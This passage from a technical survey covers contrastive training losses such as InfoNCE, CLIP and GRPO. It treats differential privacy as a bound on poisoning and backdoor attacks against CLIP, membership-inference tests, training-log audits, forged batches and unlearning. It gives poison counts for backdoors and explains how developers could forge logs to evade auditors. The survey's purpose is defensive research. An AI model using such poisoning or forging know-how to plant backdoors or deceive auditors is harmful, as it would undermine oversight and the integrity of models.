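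Using local negatives or separate clipping alone helped little or did harm, but using both reached 65.5 per cent on PEDES, which supports combining them. The final version also adds altered copies of each group's items as extra negatives. This doesn't raise the sensitivity, because each copy comes from a pair already in the group, but it added only 0.4 points on PEDES. Groups of about 4 to 16 pairs worked best with noise, while larger groups were generally better without it, with gains levelling off at 128 to 256 pairs.

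The comparison with Logit-DP is harder to interpret because these tests used temperatures of 0.5 for the image collections and 0.01 for retrieval. If the Logit-DP runs used the published constant, they added too little noise for the stated ε, about 16 times too little at a temperature of 0.01 and a batch size of 128. If they used the correct constant, the extra noise helps explain the poor results. Logit-DP was also slow because a batch of n pairs has n² similarity gradients. It took 60 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with one hour for DP-GCL.

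Some of the other coupled losses already compare examples only within local groups, such as the items in a query's list for ListMLE or the completions for a prompt for GRPO. If a record is a whole query or prompt, clipping its combined gradient to norm C gives a sensitivity of C. A trimmed loss that keeps a fixed number of examples has a sensitivity of 2C with ordinary clipping, because a new example can displace at most one other. These bounds follow from the formulas, but they don't cover a malicious node that adds a completion to every prompt's group, because that node affects every clipped gradient.

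### Privacy as a limit on poisoning

A model that changes little when one record changes also changes little when k records do. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, turned this into a bound on any poisoning attack. Let J be the average of some cost that the attacker wants to make small, such as the distance between the trained model and a target model. If the cost is never negative and δ is zero, an attacker who changes k records can't reduce J below

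J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−kε) · J(clean)

The proof applies the definition of differential privacy k times, changing one record each time. It doesn't depend on how the attacker designs the poisons. The same theorem also covers negative costs. Setting the cost to −1 when an attack succeeds and 0 when it fails, and allowing for δ, gives

P(success) ≤ e^(kε) · p₀ + δ(e^(kε) − 1)/(e^ε − 1)

where p₀ is the chance that a cleanly trained model would show the attacker's chosen behaviour anyway.

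Suppose p₀ is 0.1 per cent, roughly the chance of picking one particular class out of 1,000 at random. At ε = 1, the first term allows a success rate of up to 2 per cent with three poisons and 40 per cent with six. With seven, the term exceeds 100 per cent, so the bound guarantees nothing. At ε = 10, this happens with a single poison.

The next table applies the formula to known attacks on CLIP and gives the largest ε that would guarantee a success rate below 50 per cent. For a dataset of 3 million pairs and the δ used in the DP-GCL tests, the formula's second term adds less than 0.1 percentage points.

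| Attack on CLIP | Poisons | Largest ε |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted attack by Carlini and Terzis | 3 | 2.1 |
| ToxicTextCLIP, for one target image | 35 | 0.18 |
| Backdoor by Carlini and Terzis | 300 | 0.021 |

Yao and colleagues found that their attack stopped improving at about 35 poisons per target image, so an attacker might realistically use that many. In the DP-GCL experiments, the lowest ε was 0.2, and retrieval accuracy was far lower there than at ε = 5. The guarantee is therefore practical against a handful of poisons, but protecting against hundreds requires more noise than any of these methods has tolerated in a published test.

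Actual protection may be stronger than the guarantee. Ma and colleagues attacked private versions of two simple models, logistic regression and ridge regression. Their attacks grew stronger with more poisons and larger values of ε, as the theorem suggests, but never reached the theoretical limit. With ε = 0.1 and 317 training points, the objective that one attack tried to minimize averaged 3.43 when the attacker changed ten points, compared with 1.20 when the attacker could change every point. The gap between the attacks and the theoretical limit could mean that the bound is loose or that stronger attacks exist.

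Better mathematics can close part of the gap. *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020) also notes that the guarantee for groups of records applies to poisoning with several points, but that guarantee uses only ε and δ, not the form of the noise. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) instead analyzes DP-SGD's noise numerically, and certifies higher accuracy under poisoning than an earlier analysis did. Its tests were on classifiers of small images, and the guarantee weakened with each additional pass over the data. *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (2022) derives certificates for models trained across many users' devices. Since DP-GCL has the same privacy accounting as DP-SGD, a similar numerical analysis could probably cover it.

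Another reason for the gap is that the usual analysis assumes the worst possible record. *Gradients Look Alike* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2023) proves much stronger guarantees for many ordinary records in standard image datasets, with ε more than ten times smaller for some. If many records produce nearly the same gradient, removing one hardly changes the model. But a defender can't rely on these stronger guarantees against poisoning, because the attacker chooses the records and can make them unusual. The reasoning may also fail for contrastive losses, where similar pairs are each other's hard negatives and so can affect each other strongly.

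Clipping and noise might also stop poisons in ways that the guarantee doesn't cover. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey, describes experiments in which DP-SGD worked as a defence because poisons tended to have gradients that were longer than those of clean examples and pointed in a different direction. Clipping each example's gradient shortens the long ones, which reduces the poisons' share of the batch gradient. DP-CLIP can't do this because it shrinks the whole batch gradient by one factor. A poison that supplies a tenth of that gradient still supplies a tenth after clipping, so only the noise counters it.

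DP-GCL limits each group's contribution, but its small groups could help some backdoors. In the attack on search systems that used grammar errors, poisons in the same batch pushed one another away and weakened the backdoor. If poisons make up 0.01 per cent of the data, a poison shares a batch of 8,192 with 0.8 other poisons on average, but a group of 16 with only 0.0015. Almost no poison would then have another as a negative. Noise might outweigh this effect, but we can't tell from the formulas which matters more.

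Nobody appears to have measured poisoning of a contrastive model trained with DP-CLIP, Logit-DP or DP-GCL. Kecen Li and colleagues tested DP-GCL only against membership inference, which tries to tell whether a record was in the training data. Defences without a privacy guarantee have been tested against much heavier poisoning. Yang and colleagues report that SafeCLIP still worked when 0.5 per cent of the pairs were poisons, which is 5,000 in a dataset of a million. Guaranteeing an attack success rate below 50 per cent against 5,000 poisons would require an ε of about 0.001 under the formula above.

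## Auditing training data when the loss is batch-coupled

An auditor may want to know whether a developer trained on a particular record, whether the training data match what the developer declared, or which records caused a bad behaviour and whether deleting them would remove it. A batch-coupled loss complicates all these questions because a record also affects the model through other records' loss terms, and most auditing tools measure only its effect through its own term.

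### Membership tests on contrastive encoders

Membership inference tests whether a record was in a model's training data. For classifiers, the usual sign is an unusually low loss or high confidence. An encoder gives no confidence scores, and a pair's InfoNCE loss depends on the other captions in the batch, so tests on contrastive encoders use similarities instead.

Liu, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *EncoderMI*, introduced the first test of this kind. Contrastive training makes two crops of one image similar, and an overfitted encoder does this better for images it has trained on. The test has four steps:

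1. The auditor trains a stand-in encoder on half of a separate image collection.
2. For every image in both halves, the auditor makes ten randomly altered versions and computes the 45 similarities between their embeddings.
3. A small classifier learns to tell the two halves apart from these 45 numbers.
4. The auditor applies the classifier to similarities from the encoder under investigation.

The best version was between 86.2 and 91.4 per cent accurate on CIFAR-10, depending on how much the auditor knew about the encoder's training. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and most methods adapted from classifiers did little better. But the encoders had trained on only 10,000 images for 1,600 passes, which encourages overfitting, and the audit became less accurate as the training set grew.

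On OpenAI's CLIP, the test was 66 to 75 per cent accurate, but this is weak evidence that it detects membership. CLIP's training data are secret, so the researchers presumed that 1,000 images from a web search were members, and made non-members by joining two photographs into one image. Two crops of a joined image can show different things, as with the composites in PoisonedEncoder, so their embeddings would differ whether or not CLIP had trained on the image.

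*Practical Membership Inference Attacks Against Large-Scale Multi-Modal Models* (Ko, Jin and colleagues, 2023) tested OpenCLIP, an open reproduction of CLIP trained on LAION, a public set of 400 million image-caption pairs. The simplest test classifies a pair as a member of the training set if the model gives its image and caption very similar embeddings. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of non-members, it identified fewer than 8 per cent of members. The strongest test trains a classifier on the embeddings of known non-members and presumed members, and it identified 72 to 76 per cent of members. However, the members came from LAION and the non-members from three other collections, so the classifier may have learned to recognise which collection a pair came from rather than whether OpenCLIP was trained on it.

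*Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (Das, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) shows how serious this problem can be. On eight evaluation sets, none built for CLIP, its classifiers beat the best published membership tests without querying any model. In one set, LAION-MI, the non-members' captions are machine-translated. A classifier that looked for telltale words in the captions caught 8.9 per cent of members at a 1 per cent false-alarm rate, while the best test with access to a model caught 2.5 per cent.

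*Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes a control that would also work for CLIP. The auditor repeats the test on a model trained on entirely different data, and counts only the suspect model's extra accuracy as evidence of membership. If the control model also separates ordinary photographs from joined ones, that separation does not come from training on the audited data.

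*Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries* (Cheng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents UMID, a test designed for regulators who can inspect a model's weights but may not legally handle people's photographs. The auditor supplies only a name. Starting from random noise, the program adjusts an image until its embedding is close to the name's, and repeats this many times. Names from the training data should give closer matches that vary less between attempts. The researchers trained their own CLIP models, with 100 celebrities in the data and 100 held out, so they knew which names the test should identify.

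UMID was 90 to 95 per cent accurate on convolutional networks but only 68 to 69 per cent on ViT-B/32, the architecture of the CLIP encoder that *EncoderMI* tested. Its flags are also less reliable when members are rare. In a test where a tenth of the names were members, UMID caught 90 per cent of them and wrongly flagged 3.2 per cent of the others, so about a quarter of the flagged names were not members. At the same rates, if only 1 per cent of the names were members, 78 per cent of the flagged names would not be members. Cheng and colleagues consider tests on public models an unreliable way to judge such methods, because nobody can establish the true membership labels.

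### Comparing models trained with and without a pair

A model may give a pair a high similarity just because the caption is easy to match. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of the language model OLMo 2, points out that an auditor can correct for this with a reference model, and that the test is stronger when the reference is closer to the same model trained without the record being tested.

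Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2025), in *Captured by Captions*, use this comparison to define CLIPMem, a measure of how much a CLIP model has memorised a pair. For a model f, an image I and a caption T, they first compute an alignment score:

A(f) = sim(I, T) − average sim(I, other captions) − average sim(other images, T)

The other captions and images come from test data and are used in place of in-batch negatives, so the score doesn't depend on the pair's actual batches. CLIPMem is A(f) − A(g), where f was trained on the pair and g was not.

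The researchers trained on COCO in batches of 128 and measured 5,000 candidate pairs. After they shuffled the captions of 500 candidates, the mismatched pairs had an average CLIPMem of 0.586, compared with 0.440 for the correctly captioned pairs. The correctly captioned pairs had scored 0.438 before the shuffling, so the mismatches hardly affected how much the model memorised those pairs.

With a coupled loss, training the same model without a pair can mean leaving the pair's place in each batch empty or drawing new batches. Wenhao Wang and colleagues instead withheld all 5,000 candidates from g at once and gave it other pairs, because training two models for every pair would have taken too much computation. Each candidate's score therefore also reflects thousands of changes to the negatives. It measures how strongly the model links an image to its caption, but not how the pair changed the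 similarities between other items.

### Records seen only as negatives

In ordinary CLIP training, every pair serves as a positive whenever it serves as a negative. In search engine training, however, mining can select a passage as a negative even if it never appears as a positive. The tests above would probably miss such a passage, even though the developer has used it.

They might even suggest the wrong conclusion. Training pushes a hard negative away from the question, so the finished model should give the two a lower similarity than a model that never trained on the passage. An auditor who looks for high similarity would then be more confident that the developer hadn't used the passage. The auditor would need a two-sided test that compares the passage's similarity to particular questions with the same similarity in a reference model.

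Lee and colleagues' result on fixed batches gives a theoretical reason to expect that records used only as negatives leave a trace in the model. A random negative should leave only a faint trace, since two given pairs in CLIP's training rarely share a batch. A mined passage could be easier to detect because it can be a negative for the same question in every epoch. No one seems to have published an attempt to identify records used only as negatives.

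*Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pre-trained Models* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of whether a developer used a whole dataset, which needs only the encoder's outputs. The dataset's owner measures how similar the crops of one image are, and how much the similarity between two images changes when both are cropped. The owner then compares the suspect encoder with one trained without the dataset, using private images as known non-members. On ImageNet, the method needed only 0.1 per cent of the training set.

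However, the second measurement isn't evidence of repulsion, because cropping two training images can't change their similarity much if all crops of each image have nearly the same embedding. The method also worked on BYOL and DINO, which train without negatives. It therefore appears to detect the attraction between crops of the same image, as *EncoderMI* does.

### Replaying the training log

An auditor with access to the developer's records can check the training directly. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes that the developer hand over the data, the code, the settings and a series of saved models (checkpoints). The auditor retrains from each checkpoint to the next and measures how far the result is from the checkpoint the developer reported. Small differences are normal because hardware introduces numerical noise.

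Replaying everything would cost as much as training, so the auditor replays only suspicious segments and uses a cheaper test for the rest. For an example d and a checkpoint W, the test computes

M(d, W) = average loss on unseen examples − loss on d

In experiments on language models, M was usually highest at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d. If the developer made up a checkpoint, this peak is missing. Checking 1 per cent of the examples this way adds about 1.3 per cent to the compute needed for training.

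This test needs adjusting for InfoNCE, because the loss on a pair depends on its batch. To compute the loss for 1 per cent of the pairs in a batch of 32,768, the auditor would have to run the encoders on the whole batch, so sampling pairs saves little compute. Sampling whole batches saves more but can miss tampering. If the developer has tampered with five of the 1,000 batches in a segment and the auditor checks 10, the auditor will miss all five about 95 per cent of the time. Alternatively, the auditor could compare each pair with a fixed set of unrelated captions. This takes little compute and shows whether the model trained on the pair, but not which other pairs were in its batch.

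It matters which examples share a batch, because a developer could regroup them without changing the dataset. Choi and colleagues guard against chosen orderings by deriving the order from a cryptographic hash of the data, so that changing one record reshuffles everything. But their statistical check can only detect whether an example belongs to the right segment. Regrouping examples within a segment would pass the check, and with a coupled loss it changes the sum of the gradients even to first order. Only retraining could reveal the regrouping, and only if its effect exceeded the tolerance for hardware noise.

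The hash also includes a 32-bit number that the developer chooses, so that the same data can be used for several runs. At CLIP's scale, two given pairs rarely share a batch, but a developer could find a number that puts them in the same batch by trying about 12,000 numbers, without any training. One shared batch would rarely matter in such a long run, but it might in a short fine-tuning run. The auditor could prevent this by choosing the number after the developer has committed to the dataset.

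Undisclosed data are harder to find, because auditors can't test whether the model remembers examples they don't know about. In an experiment with GPT-2, retraining revealed extra data from a different source that made up 5 per cent of a segment. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the method misses small additions and so can't yet detect backdoors, which took only 300 poisoned examples in CLIP.

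### What the log has to contain

*Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes a standard log for this purpose, consisting of checkpoints, the identities of the examples used to reach each one, and other information such as the optimiser state. With a decomposable loss, a list of the examples in each step is nearly enough to recompute the update. Recomputing the update for a coupled loss requires more information, as the next table shows. The table's entries follow from how each method computes its loss.

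| Training method | What else to record | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| InfoNCE on several devices | The examples on each device, and whether devices shared negatives | With 128 pairs on each of 256 devices, a pair has either 127 or 32,767 negatives |
| MoCo | The queue and the key encoder at each checkpoint | Earlier versions of the key encoder produced the stored keys |
| SogCLR | The running estimate of each example's denominator | The estimates depend on earlier steps |
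| Search training with mined negatives | The chosen passages, the model that found them and any filters | A later model would choose different passages |
| Trimmed or top-k loss | The examples selected at each step | Numerical noise can move an example across the cutoff |
| GRPO | Every completion and reward in each group, and the verifier's version | A failed completion changes the weight of the successful ones |

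The log must also include the random seeds for batch order, image crops and completion sampling. If the network uses batch normalisation, how the developer split each batch between devices matters even with a decomposable loss.

Choi and colleagues exclude reinforcement learning from their protocol because the training data don't exist in advance, so the developer can't commit to them. An auditor could still replay an update from stored completions and rewards. That would confirm the arithmetic, but it wouldn't show that the model wrote the completions or that the developer kept all of them. Omitting a few failed completions would change the advantages of the rest without changing their text.

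Selection also complicates the memory test. Choi and colleagues use it to detect developers who claim to have trained on more data than they did. An honest developer who used a trimmed loss would also appear to have overstated the training data, because the model doesn't learn from discarded examples. A similar problem arises in GRPO with prompts whose completions all earn the same reward. Without a record of what training selected, the auditor can't distinguish discarded data from data the developer never used.

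### Forged batches

A log can be wrong even if every step in it replays correctly. In a forging attack, the developer replaces a batch b that contains an unwanted record with a batch b′ that doesn't, chosen so that

‖∇L(θ, b) − ∇L(θ, b′)‖ < ε

Here ε is the error the auditor tolerates. *zkUnlearner* (2025) gives this definition and notes that the two batches can differ in size. The developer trains on b, keeps its effect on the model and reports b′.

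*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) argues that if the same log could come from training with or without a record, the log can't establish whether the model has unlearned that record. It therefore argues that deletion should mean carrying out a specified procedure that outsiders can check.

Later work disputes how practical forging is. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) finds that existing attacks don't match gradients closely enough and are easy to detect. Infinitely many batches of arbitrary numbers may match, but the forger needs one made of valid data, such as real images. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) uses probability theory and finds that batches that would work as forgeries are vanishingly rare under ordinary data distributions.

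The disagreement is largely about the tolerance. With a decomposable loss, replacing one example in a batch of B changes the average gradient by only (g′ − g)/B, where g and g′ are the gradients of the old and new examples. In a large batch, this change may be small enough to pass as a match. The auditor can still detect it if honest replays differ from each other by less. Replaying on the same hardware reduces those differences, which makes forging harder. Fixing the data order in advance also helps, because the developer can no longer choose replacement batches freely.

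Coupling can make forging harder or easier. InfoNCE makes it harder because a replacement pair must have nearly the same effect both as a positive and as a negative for every other pair in the batch. A trimmed loss allows exact forgeries. In the earlier batch of six, replacing the ignored example F with any record whose loss is above the cutoff leaves the gradient unchanged. Likewise, a GRPO prompt whose completions all earn the same reward can be swapped for another such prompt.

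*The Measure of Deception* assumes that the batch gradient is an average of separate gradients, so its result doesn't rule out these exchanges. They are fairly harmless if the auditor only wants to know which records affected the model, since the hidden record had no effect at that step. They matter more if the auditor wants to know whether the developer held or processed the record.

### Finding the responsible records

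Attribution methods such as ECIF can rank the pairs most likely to have caused an error, and memorisation scores can also help identify harmful pairs. Wenhao Wang and colleagues removed the pairs with the highest memorisation scores (CLIPMem) from COCO and retrained. Removing up to 100 improved the accuracy of a classifier built on the encoder, and worked better than removing random pairs or those with the lowest image–caption similarity. Somewhere between 400 and 800 removals, it became worse than removing random pairs. On 75,000 pairs from Conceptual Captions, this happened between 1,600 and 3,200 removals.

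This is probably because CLIP also memorises unusual images with correct captions, which help it recognise rare things. A high score therefore justifies inspecting a pair but doesn't prove that the pair is harmful.

Deliberate poisons may be harder to find with CLIPMem than shuffled captions. A model can learn a shuffled caption only from that pair, whereas the 300 patched images in a backdoor attack all reinforce the same association. If the reference model is trained without a few of them, it will still learn the backdoor from the rest, and the missing ones will have low CLIPMem scores. The auditor would have to withhold most of the poisons together, which requires already suspecting them as a group.

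### Deletion that leaves the negatives behind

Once an auditor identifies the harmful records, the developer can retrain without them or try to make the existing model forget them, which researchers call unlearning. *The Measure of Deception* links the demand for unlearning to the "right to be forgotten" in the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law. The simplest unlearning method is gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training step to raise the loss on the records to be forgotten.

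With InfoNCE, reversing a pair's own loss term doesn't undo the pair's effect as a negative in the batch's other terms. In the batch of three, pair 3's full contribution to one training step raises the parameter for caption 3's similarity by 0.033η. Reversing only the pair's own term lowers the parameter by about 0.213η, which leaves it 0.180η lower than if pair 3 had never been in the batch.

The model has lost the link between image 3 and caption 3, but it still pushes caption 3 away from the other images. A membership test that looks for high similarity would classify the pair as unused, and the developer might present this as proof of deletion. The two-sided test suggested earlier might show that the pair was used, because the caption's similarities would be lower than in a model that had never trained on it.

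To undo the pair's whole effect on one step, the developer would have to subtract the batch gradient without the pair from the batch gradient with it, and apply the difference in reverse. This requires the batch log and the parameters at that step, and still ignores how the step affected later ones. Removing the pair's effect exactly requires returning to the last checkpoint before the model first saw the pair and replaying the training with the pair's place in the batch left empty. In a run of 30 epochs, a pair first appears halfway through the first epoch on average, so the replay would repeat about 98 per cent of the training.

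Han and colleagues, whose method makes an already trained CLIP model unlearn mismatched pairs, argue that gradient ascent has another problem. It makes the model forget a pair without giving it anything to learn instead, which can damage the rest of the embedding space. They therefore train an artificial "negative" caption for each pair, with roughly the opposite meaning to the original. If a pair seems mismatched, the method forbids matching the image to its old caption but allows matching it to the negative one. It then finds the best overall matching between images and captions in the batch and fine-tunes the model towards it.

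The method also repairs some of the damage from false negatives by letting an image partly match other captions in the batch, but it doesn't reverse the effects that a particular deleted caption had on other images during the original training. It uses new batches and doesn't require a record of the old ones. Han and colleagues accept that retraining is the ideal standard and that their method is approximate. They report better results on downstream tasks than a robust pre-training method that needs more computation, but good performance on these tasks doesn't show that a record's influence has gone.

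A stricter test would compare the unlearned model with one retrained without the deleted image-caption pair. It would measure the similarity between the image and its caption, and between each of them and their former batch partners. In 30 epochs with batches of 32,768, a pair has up to 983,010 partners. Most of them are affected very little, so the test could focus on the hardest negatives. If the developer had compared pairs only within groups of 16, as in DP-GCL, the pair would have at most 450 partners.
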